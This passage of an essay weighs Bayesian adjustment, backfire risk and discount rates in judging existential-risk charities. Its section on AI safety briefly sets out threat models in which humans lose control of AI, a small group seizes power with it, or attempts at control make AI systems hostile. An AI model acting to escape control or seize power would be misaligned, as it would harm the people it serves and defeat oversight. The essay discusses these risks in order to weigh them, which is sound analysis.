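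In the sequel, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky calculates how more evidence changes the adjusted value. If K independent estimates all equal X, and each has an error of X, their combined error is X/√K and the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²/K). When X is 10, the adjusted value is 0.1 with one estimate, 0.9 with ten and 5 with a hundred. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, a donor gains more from checking a claim from many angles than from refining a single calculation. The checks have to be independent, but he warned that cost-effectiveness estimates tend to share data and assumptions. For example, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three biosecurity estimates all rely on the same guess about how much the investment would help.

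The argument that the adjusted value falls toward zero as the claim grows relies on two assumptions. One is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. In a comment on the sequel, the philosopher Toby Ord doubted that it should grow so fast and suggested the square root of X as one alternative. The adjusted value would then be X/(1 + X), which rises steadily toward 1. If the error grew more slowly still, the adjusted value would rise without limit. Karnofsky replied that with proportional growth, the chance that the right estimate is zero or less stays the same however large the claim is, which seemed to him a fair description of back-of-the-envelope calculations. That description fits a claim that someone has more or less made up, but it fits less well when one input is uncertain and the others are known, because better knowledge of the uncertain input would shrink the error without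 shrinking the claim.

The other assumption is that the prior average is zero. Karnofsky explained in the sequel that zero stands for the value of an average donation, which he was not assuming to be useless. An extravagant claim with no support therefore falls back to that value. This is a good reason not to fund a programme ahead of the best alternatives, but it doesn't show that the programme does no good. The formula also gives a positive number, however small, for any particular claim, and reaches zero only in the limit.

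### Testing the prior

The fullest reply to Karnofsky is *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, the 2013 essay that also estimated the value of asteroid searches. Steven Kaas wrote it with funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk charity that Karnofsky had criticised. The essay therefore came from an interested party, but readers can check its arguments without relying on its author.

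Kaas first warns against counting the prior twice. The adjustment assumes that the estimate reflects only the evidence about one programme, but whoever made the estimate has probably already allowed for most programmes disappointing. Suppose the donor already considered the poor record of past campaigns when estimating a 14.5% chance of policy change. Moving that estimate halfway toward 4% would reduce it to 9.25%, and lower the programme's chance of working from 5.8% to 3.7%, for no new reason. Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended adjusting twice on the same grounds. The mistake is still easy to make, because people seldom say which doubts they have already included in an estimate.

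The essay's main objection is that a normal prior is far too confident. Under such a prior, a value ten standard deviations above the average is only e^-50, or about 10^-22, times as likely as the average value. To test whether anyone really holds such a belief, Kaas imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if a claim is true and is fair otherwise. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the claim, so someone who started at 10^-22 would need more than 70 heads in a row before thinking the claim as likely as not, whereas most people would reach that point much sooner.

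The case where an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 falls to 5 is odd for a related reason. If the prior were right, an estimate that high would occur about once in a trillion tries, so a donor who received one should suspect that the prior is wrong instead of accepting 5. With an error of 10, the same estimate is unremarkable, although the prior still gives a true value of 10 practically no chance.

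Historical evidence also counts against the normal prior. Carl Shulman, commenting on GiveWell's sequel, pointed out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A normal distribution puts only one case in tens of thousands more than four standard deviations above the mean, and one in hundreds of billions more than seven. Someone who held that prior could never accept the evidence for vaccines, because fraud or error would be more likely explanations. Karnofsky conceded that a normal distribution of lives saved was unreasonable, and said he had used it to keep the mathematics simple. He thought a log-normal distribution quite defensible.

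In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, so most programmes are mediocre and a few are hundreds of times better. Suppose the median programme has a value of 1, and the natural logarithms of both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 2. True values then typically differ from the median by a factor of about seven, and estimates typically err by the same factor. An estimate of 10,000 is adjusted as follows.

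1. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, and the logarithm of the prior median is 0.
2. The spread and the error are equal, so the weight is one half and the adjusted logarithm is 4.6. This corresponds to a median of 100.
3. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of 2. The average of a log-normal distribution exceeds its median by a factor of e raised to half the variance, which here is e, or 2.72.
4. The expected value is therefore about 270.

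The adjustment cuts the estimate by 97%, but the programme's adjusted value is still 37 times the prior average of 7.4. With these spreads, the adjusted value grows with the square root of the original estimate, so an estimate 100 times larger gives an adjusted value 10 times larger.

Kaas criticised Karnofsky for leaving out the third step, which matters more when the remaining uncertainty is wider. Karnofsky said that he had redone his analysis with the correct formula and that the results hardly changed. Both can be right, depending on the size of the error. The closest match to Karnofsky's original assumption is an error in the logarithm as large as the logarithm of the claim itself. With that error, a claim of 10,000 falls to about 10, which is little better than the prior average. A log-normal prior can't bring the value to zero, though, because it rules out useless and harmful programmes.

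The same method applies to the example programme. Suppose the donor estimates its cost at $1,250 per life saved, the median programme of its kind costs $50,000 per life, and the spread and error are the same as before. The adjusted cost is about $2,900 per life, which is still better than the alternative. If programmes of this kind typically differ by a factor of 2.7 instead of seven, the adjusted cost is about $16,000 and the alternative is much better. The donor's choice therefore depends on how much these programmes differ, which nobody has measured.

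### When the value vanishes

To avoid arguing over the shapes of curves, Kaas also treats an intervention as all-or-nothing. Either the estimate E is right, or the reasoning behind it fails completely and the true value is 0. If p is the probability that the estimate is right, given all the evidence, the expected value is p × E.

As claims grow, their expected value approaches zero only if p falls faster than E rises. Suppose the example programme has a 10% chance of saving 80,000 lives in expectation, and two rival programmes with the same cost are claimed to save 10 and 100 times as many. The table shows the expected lives saved if the probability falls at three different rates.

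| Lives saved if the claim is right | Probability falls with the square root of the claim | Probability falls in proportion to the claim | Probability falls with the square of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 800,000 | 25,300 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 8,000,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 80 |

Karnofsky's formula, X/(X² + 1), belongs in the last column. It equals X multiplied by 1/(X² + 1), so his model values a claim of X as if it had a 1 in (X² + 1) chance of being right and were otherwise worth nothing.

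Karnofsky stated a version of the same condition in his last comment on the sequel. He wrote that the crucial question is whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected his conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior that meets this condition. Any other prior would have strange implications, such as an obligation to give money to a stranger who promises a large enough miracle, a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging.

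Kaas answers that a prior can satisfy Karnofsky's condition without settling the matter, since evidence can outweigh the prior. His example is a power law, in which the chance of saving at least X lives per million dollars is (10/X)^1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. A donor can dismiss nearly all of those million charities at a glance, because they aren't trying to do the most good possible. The donor also doesn't have to find the single best one. If one of a hundred remaining candidates saves 100,000 lives per million dollars, picking among them at random is enough to match the expected value of a charity certain to save 1,000.

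If the example programme works, it saves 8,000 lives per million dollars. Under Kaas's prior, only about 1 charity in 23,000 does that well. Raising that chance to the 2.5% needed to break even would take evidence about 600 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Three successful independent tests would be enough if each was nine times more likely to succeed if the claim is true. But Kaas notes that repeated tests of one step help only up to a point while the other steps remain uncertain. For example, laboratory tests could show that the safeguard works, but not that governments would adopt it.

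The needed evidence may therefore be hard to get. Kaas compares it with recognising an acquaintance in a foreign country, where a glance at a face is strong enough evidence to overcome odds of billions to one, but nobody can recognise an effective programme that way.

A donor needs an extreme prior to reject a claim only when the claimed benefit is far greater than that of the alternatives. Kaas uses an estimate by Anna Salamon that research on AI risk saves about eight people now alive per dollar. He compares it with aid that saves a life for $1,000, and concludes that a donor who prefers the aid must give Salamon's estimate less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The claim for the example programme is much more modest, so a donor can reject it by giving it less than a 1 in 40 chance of being right.

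The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022) reaches a similar result in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* by looking at errors in the probabilities themselves. He supposes that people are as likely to judge a tiny probability ten times too high as ten times too low. Their judgments are then too high on average, because an error upward adds more than an error downward takes away. The average of 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14, for example, is nearly four times the middle value. People should plan to discount long shots for this reason, but Russell finds that the discount is always finite, so a large enough prize still outweighs it. A surprisingly low probability should likewise be revised upward. In his simplest case, a probability is equally likely to be 10^-16 or 10^-20, and the judge can't tell which. A judgment of 10^-16 is then twice as large as it should be, and a judgment of 10^-20 is about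 5,000 times too small.

### What remains in dispute

Karnofsky commented on Kaas's essay that he had always agreed with its title. He thought the adjustment only "defeats an existential risk charity that makes no strong arguments" for being able to make a difference and relies on the size of the stakes. Kaas thinks donors have to investigate each charity, allow for its tendency to overrate itself, and check that more money wouldn't do harm, rather than support the first one that names a large number. Karnofsky thought he and Kaas probably disagreed about how strong a charity's case must be, and about whether MIRI's was strong enough.

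Kaas and Shulman also mean something different by the prior than Karnofsky does. They take it to describe the amount of good that programmes turn out to do, so they point to vaccines and the Green Revolution. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, says that his prior describes how good an action looks to a well-informed judge before anyone knows the outcome. If a naive investor buys 100 shares, several may soar even though each was a poor bet at the time. Nick Beckstead made a similar point in a comment on Kaas's essay. Past successes refute a narrow prior only if people could have known in advance that they were outstanding bets. This weakens the appeal to history but doesn't refute it, because a donor today can know from trials that vaccines are an outstanding bet.

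Karnofsky says his argument needs only a modestly informative prior and an estimate so rough that it carries almost no information, not thin tails or absurdly small probabilities. He also thinks someone can give a claim a very low probability and still be open-minded about it. If someone draws a random whole number between 1 and 10^100, each number starts with a chance of about 10^-100, yet people readily believe whichever one is announced. This is a fair answer to the charge of dogmatism. But the 2014 article uses medians instead of averages, because the averages of very fat-tailed distributions came out unrealistically high. Expected value is an average, and the case for many existential risk programmes rests entirely on the rare large successes that a median ignores. The article therefore doesn't show that the expected value of these programmes falls to an ordinary level.

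The deepest disagreement is over how to combine a calculation with ordinary experience. Suppose we estimate the value of a donation at 1 from experience, with an error of 1, and at 1,000 from a calculation, with an error of 1,000. Karnofsky's formulas treat both estimates as noisy measurements of the same quantity, which gives an adjusted value of 1.001, so the calculation hardly matters. Kaas's all-or-nothing bet treats them as rival hypotheses. If the calculation has a 1% chance of being right, the expected value is then about 11, nearly all of it from the calculation.

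The two methods suit different parts of an estimate. Whether governments adopt a safeguard is close to a yes-or-no question, so it makes sense to give adoption a probability and multiply by it. The size of the safeguard's effect is a measured or guessed quantity, so a donor should pull it toward the prior. For the example programme, that means keeping the chance that it works separate from the 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk it is supposed to achieve if it does.

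## Allowing for interventions that make things worse

The example programme might also backfire. Its research could show an attacker how to get around the safeguard, or a government that adopts the safeguard might drop a better precaution to save money.

To allow for this, a donor replaces the chance of working with a net chance:

net chance = (chance of helping × size of the help) − (chance of backfiring × size of the harm)

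Both sizes are multiples of the programme's full effect, so a harm of size 1 raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. In the table, the chance of helping stays at 10% and a backfire is assumed to do as much harm as a success does good.

| Chance of backfiring | Net chance | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| 4% | 6% | 4,800 | $2,080 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 2,000 | $5,000 |
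| 9% | 1% | 800 | $12,500 |
| 10% | 0% | 0 | none saved |
| 12% | −2% | −1,600 | lives lost |

The programme becomes a worse buy than the $5,000 alternative once the chance of backfiring passes 7.5%, well before its expected value falls to zero. That value is zero only if the expected harm exactly equals the expected benefit. At a 9.9% chance of backfiring, the programme still saves 80 lives in expectation, and at 10.1% it loses 80. Someone who thinks the programme is about as likely to hurt as to help can conclude that its expected value is small, but not that it is zero.

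These thresholds depend on the size of the harm. If a backfire does twice as much harm as a success does good, the programme's expected value equals the alternative's at a 3.75% chance of backfiring and reaches zero at 5%. If a backfire does half as much harm as a success does good, the thresholds are 15% and 20%.

A donor who is unsure how likely the programme is to backfire can use the average probability. If the probability is equally likely to be 2% or 12%, the average is 7%, and the programme saves a life for about $4,200. It is then worth funding, although there is a 50% chance that a better-informed donor would call it harmful.

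### A backfire that researchers measured

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began a programme called Scared Straight, which tried to frighten teenagers out of crime by showing them what prison was like. According to a 1979 television documentary, 16 of 17 delinquents who attended stayed out of trouble for the next three months. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme. The film included no figures for similar teenagers who had not attended.

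*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine trials of such prison visits, with 946 participants. In New Jersey, 41% of those who attended committed new offences, compared with 11% of those who did not. The figures were 43% and 17% in a Michigan trial, and 81% and 67% in California, where the researchers counted arrests. All seven trials with usable figures pointed toward harm, although only two were statistically significant on their own. Their combined odds ratio was 1.72 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.62). At that ratio, if a third of a group would have reoffended without a visit, about 46% would do so after one.

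The trials were small, and the New Jersey one had a serious flaw, because three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers did not assign them to the groups correctly. When *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2013), the review's version for the medical evidence network Cochrane, excludes that trial, the odds ratio falls to 1.47. The confidence interval still lies entirely above 1, the value for no effect, though only just.

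Without control groups, the evidence would have looked good. Participants, parents and teachers surveyed in Illinois unanimously supported the programme. In California, those who attended did better on all eight measures of attitude, even though more of them were later arrested. A donor who judges work on existential risk by the enthusiasm of the people involved, or by an intermediate measure, could also mistake harmful work for helpful work, and would have no trial results to check against.

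Scared Straight is well known because it backfired, so it doesn't show how often interventions backfire. Medicine offers a broader comparison. *Consent revisited*, a paper on how trial participants react to results, reports that new treatments beat existing ones just over half the time, even though researchers run trials only when they have reasonable grounds to expect a benefit. This shows that informed people with good intentions can be only slightly better than chance at improving on what already exists. It doesn't give the rate of outright harm, because a new treatment that does worse than an old one may still be better than nothing.

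### How AI safety work could do harm

In AI safety, the case for expecting interventions to backfire rests on plausible mechanisms rather than trials. Schmied (2026) listed the mechanisms he took seriously in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a June post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

One way safety work can make things worse is by speeding up AI. Methods that make a system easier to control can also make it more useful, and safety organisations attract talent and money to the field. Schmied notes that safety advocates contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading AI companies.

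The writer Wei Dai describes a less obvious way that solving safety problems can speed up AI, in an argument reprinted in *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on backfire in AI safety. Company leaders and governments can see some safety problems and are unlikely to allow a system's release until someone solves them. Other problems are obscure, and leaders may release a system without noticing them. Solving a visible problem removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. But if leaders would release the system with the visible problem unsolved, solving it is simply good.

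Safety work can also give false reassurance. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the chance of disaster by 20% each time a company uses a system in a dangerous setting. If the company responds by using the system in such settings 30% more often, the total risk rises by about 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The safeguard is harmful on balance if this use grows by more than 25%.

Regulation can go wrong in more ways, since bad rules can make AI more dangerous or increase the risk of war between great powers. Activists can also turn people against the cause. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks polarisation is a bigger problem in AI than in global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. He says in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, that for almost any aim in AI, a coalition is trying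 to do the opposite. He adds that technical researchers can't avoid the problem, because their results influence policy too.

Concentration of power is the hardest of these harms to avoid, because some measures against one danger directly increase another. Having fewer AI companies would make it easier for governments to regulate them and for the companies to coordinate. But the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, also quoted in *Quotes*, points out that this would give a few people control of a very powerful technology, which has historically turned out badly.

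Suppose a policy removes a tenth of the risk that humans lose control of AI, but adds one percentage point to the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control is 50%, the policy removes five points of risk and adds one. If it is 0.1%, the policy removes 0.01 points and still adds one. The policy is worthwhile only if the risk of losing control is above 10%. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that equally well-informed people put this risk anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, so they will disagree about whether the policy helps or harms.

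Schmied also lists stranger possibilities, such as that trying to control AI systems could make them hostile, or could harm systems that have moral standing. He gives no probability or size for any of the harms, so the list can't show that they outweigh the benefits. A list of unplanned benefits might be just as long. Karnofsky says people once told him it was senseless to work on GiveWell if he understood what was coming in AI, but he believes GiveWell's success ended up helping AI safety a lot. Schmied estimates a 60% or so chance that AI safety work has been good on balance so far, but says he is very unsure of this figure.

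### Safety measures that postpone failure

These harms are all side effects, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that a safety measure can also make things worse while doing exactly what its designers intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

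Their argument about AI has four premises.

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people add safety measures than if they don't.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

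If all four are true, people should not add the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't let them become more dangerous later.

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI became as good at preventing harm as at causing it, the balance would fluctuate, and one lapse by a very powerful system could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually, but they don't make one certain.

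Other critics reject the second premise and propose limiting the damage when a failure occurs. Cappelen and colleagues think this approach faces the same obstacles, and that damage is often harder to undo than to prevent. They concede that some measures do both. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so she might be safer with them.

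Another reply is that it is a mistake to focus on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first attack much bigger, but is plainly right. They agree, but argue that AI may be different because an early disaster could make later ones less likely.

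Suppose that without a certain safety measure, an AI failure soon kills 1 million people. The measure prevents that failure, but AI then grows more powerful, and there is an 80% chance of a later failure that kills 10 million. The expected death toll with the measure is therefore 8 million. If the early disaster would have led people to prevent the later one, the toll without the measure is only 1 million, so the measure adds 7 million expected deaths. If the later disaster would have followed anyway, the toll without the measure is 11 million, so the measure saves 3 million lives in expectation. The measure reduces expected deaths if the later disaster has more than a 70% chance of following the early one.

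The case against safety measures therefore relies on people responding to an early disaster by stopping AI development, or at least limiting how powerful AI becomes. If they merely added better safeguards and carried on, those safeguards would again let AI become more powerful before it fails. But a campaign can aim for a stop or a limit directly, without waiting for a disaster. A limit on power doesn't fit the third premise, because it keeps AI from becoming more powerful before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some kinds of research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Even if the argument is sound, it counts only against safeguards that let development continue.

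### Whether trying to help beats not trying

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum addressed the more general worry that nobody can tell helpful safety work from harmful work. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, MichaelStJules (2021) asked why anyone should expect such work to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale rather than increase it. The commenter steve2152, who declared a conflict of interest, replied with a story about a board game.

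In steve2152's example, two equally skilled teams get an hour with the rulebook of a complicated new game. One team studies it and plans, while the other throws it away and watches television. The first team has no feedback, and some of its plans may be counterproductive, but steve2152 would still bet on it because its planning only has to be better than none. The same applies to research on how AI might fail.

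This is a good argument for thinking about the problem in private. It is weaker for publishing or campaigning because, as MichaelStJules pointed out, other people may use the results for their own ends. The players also agree on what winning means, while people who work on AI often want incompatible things. The organisers of Scared Straight were trying to help, but the teenagers would have been better off without the programme.

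Steve2152's other suggestion was to look for harms project by project. Some research would be useful on some plausible views and harmless on all of them, such as working out what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI system's memory. Researchers can simply publish this kind of work. Other work would be good on some views and bad on others, and researchers can often change it to remove the danger. Steve2152 and MichaelStJules disagreed mainly about how much work is of the first kind. Steve2152 thought most technical research was, but MichaelStJules was much more doubtful and thought the uncertainty might be too deep for any overall estimate.

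MichaelStJules also quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Whenever Muehlhauser looked into an AI-related intervention, he concluded that it was "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive", so he mostly funded research and training instead. Steve2152 replied that Muehlhauser was probably talking about policy work, where harmless projects may be rarer.

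Screening can restore a lot of value even if it is far from perfect. Suppose a donor is considering 100 programmes like the example, of which 10 would help, 10 would do equal harm and 80 would do nothing. Funding them all would save no lives in expectation. If the donor identifies half of the harmful programmes, wrongly rejects one helpful one and doesn't recognise any of the 80 useless ones, 94 programmes remain, of which 9 help and 5 harm. Funding these would cost $940 million and save an expected 320,000 lives. Before the cost of screening, that is about $2,940 per life, which still beats the alternative.

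### Odds of 51 to 49

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether people working on AI safety can be reasonably confident that they are helping, or whether the odds are more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He meant the effect on humanity's whole future, over billions of years. Wiblin thought some work had odds of about 60 to 40 over the next few decades, though he expected most of it to make no difference in the end. Karnofsky agreed that such odds are more reasonable for a narrower goal.

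To convert these odds into a net chance, a donor also needs to know how likely the work is to make any difference. In the table, that likelihood is assumed to be 20% for the example programme, and help and harm are assumed to be equally large.

| Odds of helping, if it makes a difference | Net chance | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 4% | 3,200 | $3,125 |
| 55 to 45 | 2% | 1,600 | $6,250 |
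| 51 to 49 | 0.4% | 320 | $31,250 |
| 49 to 51 | −0.4% | −320 | lives lost |

The programme needs odds of slightly better than 56 to 44 to beat the $5,000 alternative, so Wiblin's odds would justify funding it and Karnofsky's would not. The 55 to 45 row matches the least certain projects in the Rethink Priorities model.

Karnofsky nevertheless thinks AI safety is a great cause to work in, because the stakes are large. If 100 times as much were at stake, odds of 51 to 49 would make the programme worth 32,000 lives, at about $310 each. He accepts that his own work may turn out to have done harm. He also thinks that doubt about whether such work helps or harms shrinks AI's advantage over other causes, so that it is probably the most important one but not by orders of magnitude. He has a personal interest in the matter, since he works for an AI company that his wife co-founded.

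Larger stakes multiply the harm as well as the good. At odds of 49 to 51, the same hundredfold increase turns an expected loss of 320 lives into one of 32,000. A donor who relies on large stakes therefore has to be right about whether the programme is more likely to help than to harm, and when the odds are this close to even, a small error can change the answer. At 51 to 49, the programme has a 10.2% chance of helping and a 9.8% chance of harming. If the donor has overlooked one risk that raises the chance of harm by half a percentage point, the expected value is negative. For a programme with a 10% chance of helping and a 4% chance of harming, the same oversight would only reduce the net chance of helping from 6% to 5.5%.

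If donors were as likely to overlook benefits as harms, these oversights would cancel out on average, and the expected value would still be positive. Karnofsky doubts that donors overlook both equally. He thinks people tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and that the odds move closer to even as they learn more. Bayesian adjustment can do this too. It can also reverse the odds if similar work has usually done slightly more harm than good, but not if the prior odds are even.

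A fair comparison with global health has to count far-future effects on both sides, along with the uncertainty they bring. The $5,000 price counts only the lives that malaria nets save now. Karnofsky says that if we judged nets by their effects on all future generations, the odds that they do good would also be very close to even.

Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI safety would have only a 51% chance of improving matters. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better, because the errors of many projects partly cancel out. If 2,500 independent projects of equal size each had a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing harm, together they would have about an 84% chance of doing more good than harm, and 10,000 such projects would have about a 98% chance. Errors that the projects share don't cancel out. For example, if safety research in general brings dangerous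 AI closer, doubling the research would double that effect too.

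## Discounting for what may change before the benefit arrives

A programme that is more likely to help than to harm can still achieve nothing if its benefit is years away. Suppose governments adopt the example programme's safeguard, but the pandemic it guards against comes 20 years later, if at all. In the meantime, a new technology could make the safeguard useless, or a war could break up the agencies that run it. A longer wait gives such events more time to happen.

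An uncertainty discount rate is the yearly rate at which a donor marks down a future benefit because something unforeseen may cancel it. If the chance of cancellation is r in each year, the benefit has a chance of 1 − r of surviving one year and (1 − r)^t of surviving t years. Real events don't wait for the end of the year, so we can divide each year into n parts, with a chance of r/n in each. The chance of surviving t years is then (1 − r/n)^(nt). As n grows, this approaches

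e^(−rt),

where e is about 2.718. The benefit is worth this fraction of its face value. At 1.4% a year for 20 years the fraction is 75.6%, while the yearly version gives 75.4%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

The table applies a rate of 1.4%, which comes from GiveWell, to the example programme at a 10% chance of working.

| Years until the benefit | Value kept | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
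|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| 10 | 87% | 6,950 | $1,440 |
| 20 | 76% | 6,050 | $1,650 |
| 50 | 50% | 3,970 | $2,520 |
| 99 | 25% | 2,000 | $5,000 |

The programme does more good per dollar than the $5,000 alternative unless its benefit is at least about 99 years away. But the programme is supposed to reduce the chance of extinction this century, which has only 74 years left. If the benefit accrues evenly over those years, the programme keeps 62% of its value and saves a life for about $2,000.

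If the benefit takes 20 years to arrive, the rate would have to be 6.9% a year for the programme to only break even. At that rate, there is a 50% chance that something cancels the benefit within ten years, compared with about 50 years at a rate of 1.4%.

No finite rate brings the value to zero. At 6.9% a year, a benefit 100 years away is still worth about 8 lives. But the formula assumes that an unforeseen change can at worst cancel the benefit. If one such change in five made the safeguard as harmful as it would have been helpful, the programme's expected value at 1.4% would reach zero after about 128 years and then become negative. Unforeseen changes can also make a benefit larger. For example, the safeguard would matter more if pathogens became easier to engineer, as they might. A donor who expects either kind of change has to estimate it separately.

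### Other reasons to discount

People discount future benefits for several reasons, only some of which involve uncertainty. GiveWell uses a 4% discount rate, mainly for future gains in income, and lists the rate's components in an internal note that was not formally vetted (GiveWell, 2020).

| Reason | Share of the 4% |
|---|---|
| People will be richer, so extra income will help them less | 1.7 points |
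| Something unforeseen may cancel the benefit | 1.4 points |
| Benefits that GiveWell doesn't measure, such as better nutrition, compound over time | 0.9 points |
| Sooner is better than later for its own sake (pure time preference) | 0 points |

Only the 1.4 points discount for uncertainty. A dollar is less useful to a richer person, but growing richer doesn't make anyone's death less bad. The compounding benefits also have little to do with preventing extinction, because they come from having more money to spend early on.

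Pure time preference is a value judgment, and GiveWell sets it at zero. Economists often object that a zero rate has absurd consequences. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on one common set of assumptions, it would require a society to save about two-thirds of its income. Kudymowa and Hu, in *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, reply that this happens only if the uncertainty discount is also zero. They also found that many published rates of "pure time preference" actually reflect the risk of death or extinction. In a survey of over 200 experts that Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the most common rate was zero and the average was 1.1%, but Kudymowa and Hu suspect that some of the experts were including uncertainty. A doner who takes a rate from this literature and then adds an uncertainty discount may be counting the same uncertainty twice.

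GiveWell's treatment of health is a closer precedent for the example programme than its treatment of income. According to the 2020 note, GiveWell did not discount averted deaths. By 2023, according to Kudymowa and Hu, it was discounting health benefits, but only by the 1.4%. Most health studies discount health and money at the same rate. A standard argument for using one rate is that if health is discounted less than costs, a programme looks better the longer a funder postpones it, so the funder should wait forever. Kudymowa and Hu reply that no funder behaves this way, and that the argument assumes people's willingness to pay for health stays constant, when it seems to be growing.

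The discount rate should also leave out doubt that stays the same over time. If the safeguard has a 50% chance of being scientifically sound, that chance is the same whether a pandemic comes in 20 years or in 40. A donor who converted the programme's 10% chance of working into a yearly rate over 20 years would get 11.5%. At that rate, a benefit 40 years away would have only a 1% chance of arriving, even though the science hadn't changed.

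The fading of a benefit is also separate from the discount. In *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), GiveWell estimates the value of one-off cash grants to poor families. It assumes the gains shrink by 20% a year from the second year onward, then applies the 4% discount on top of that.

### Where the 1.4% comes from

The figure is the judgment of one researcher, James Snowden, who led GiveWell's work on the rate. He estimated the yearly likelihood that an unforeseen event or a longer-term change would prevent the expected benefits. The examples in the note are major changes in economic structure, catastrophe and political instability. The rate leaves out the chance that the person who should benefit dies first, because GiveWell allows for that elsewhere. A second researcher, Caitlin McGugan, preferred an overall rate of 6% but thought 4% was reasonable.

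GiveWell commissioned Kudymowa and Hu's review from Rethink Priorities in 2023. Kudymowa and Hu tentatively recommended keeping the 1.4%, but Rethink Priorities rated its confidence in this advice as low. They had spent little time on the question and found no strong reason to change the figure. They proposed raising the overall rate to 4.3% because of a higher forecast of economic growth and a small correction to a formula.

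They also thought 1.4% was roughly in line with other organisations' figures, which range from about 0.1% to 2.3%. This is weak support because the range is wide and the figures measure different things. Open Philanthropy's 0.225% covers only extinction and comes from Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance. A figure of 1.3% for India comes from ordinary death rates, which GiveWell deliberately excludes from its rate.

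The highest figure, 2.3%, comes from SoGive, another charity evaluator. SoGive added up separate estimates for nuclear weapons, geopolitical instability, pandemics, AI and other catastrophes, and described the total as very uncertain. A sum like this is easier to check than a single overall judgment, because a critic can dispute each component separately.

The next table shows how much value a benefit keeps at four of these rates.

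| Yearly rate | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.225% | 96% | 80% | 32% |
| 1.4% | 76% | 25% | 0.09% |
| 2.3% | 63% | 10% | 0.001% |

If the example programme's benefit is 20 years away, it saves a life for about $1,280 at the lowest discount rate and $1,980 at the highest, so the donor doesn't need to decide which rate is right. But if the benefit is 500 years away, the choice of rate changes its value by a factor of about 60,000.

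A donor who expects AI to transform society soon could argue for a rate well above 2.3% if the transformation would cancel the programme's benefit. A 50% chance of such a transformation within ten years implies a rate of 6.9% a year, which is enough to bring the example programme down to break-even. But a transformation might not cancel the benefit. People might still be vulnerable to pandemics, and those the safeguard saved might have longer and better lives ahead of them. If the programme were meant to make AI safer, its benefit would come when powerful AI arrived.

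The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published evaluations of Kudymowa and Hu's review in January 2026. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators generally approved of the review's coverage of the literature and agreed with the zero rate of pure time preference, but disagreed with some of its treatment of health and of how income affects welfare. Their most practical criticism is that GiveWell's 4% applies to percentage gains in income. A fixed sum of money is a smaller percentage of a larger income, so when incomes are growing, the equivalent rate for gains in dollars is over 7%.

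As the criticism shows, a donor who uses a discount rate from elsewhere without checking what it covers can badly misjudge a programme's cost-effectiveness. Over 20 years, the example programme costs $1,650 per life at 1.4%, $2,780 at 4% and $5,070 at 7%. At 7%, the donor would wrongly conclude that the alternative was better.

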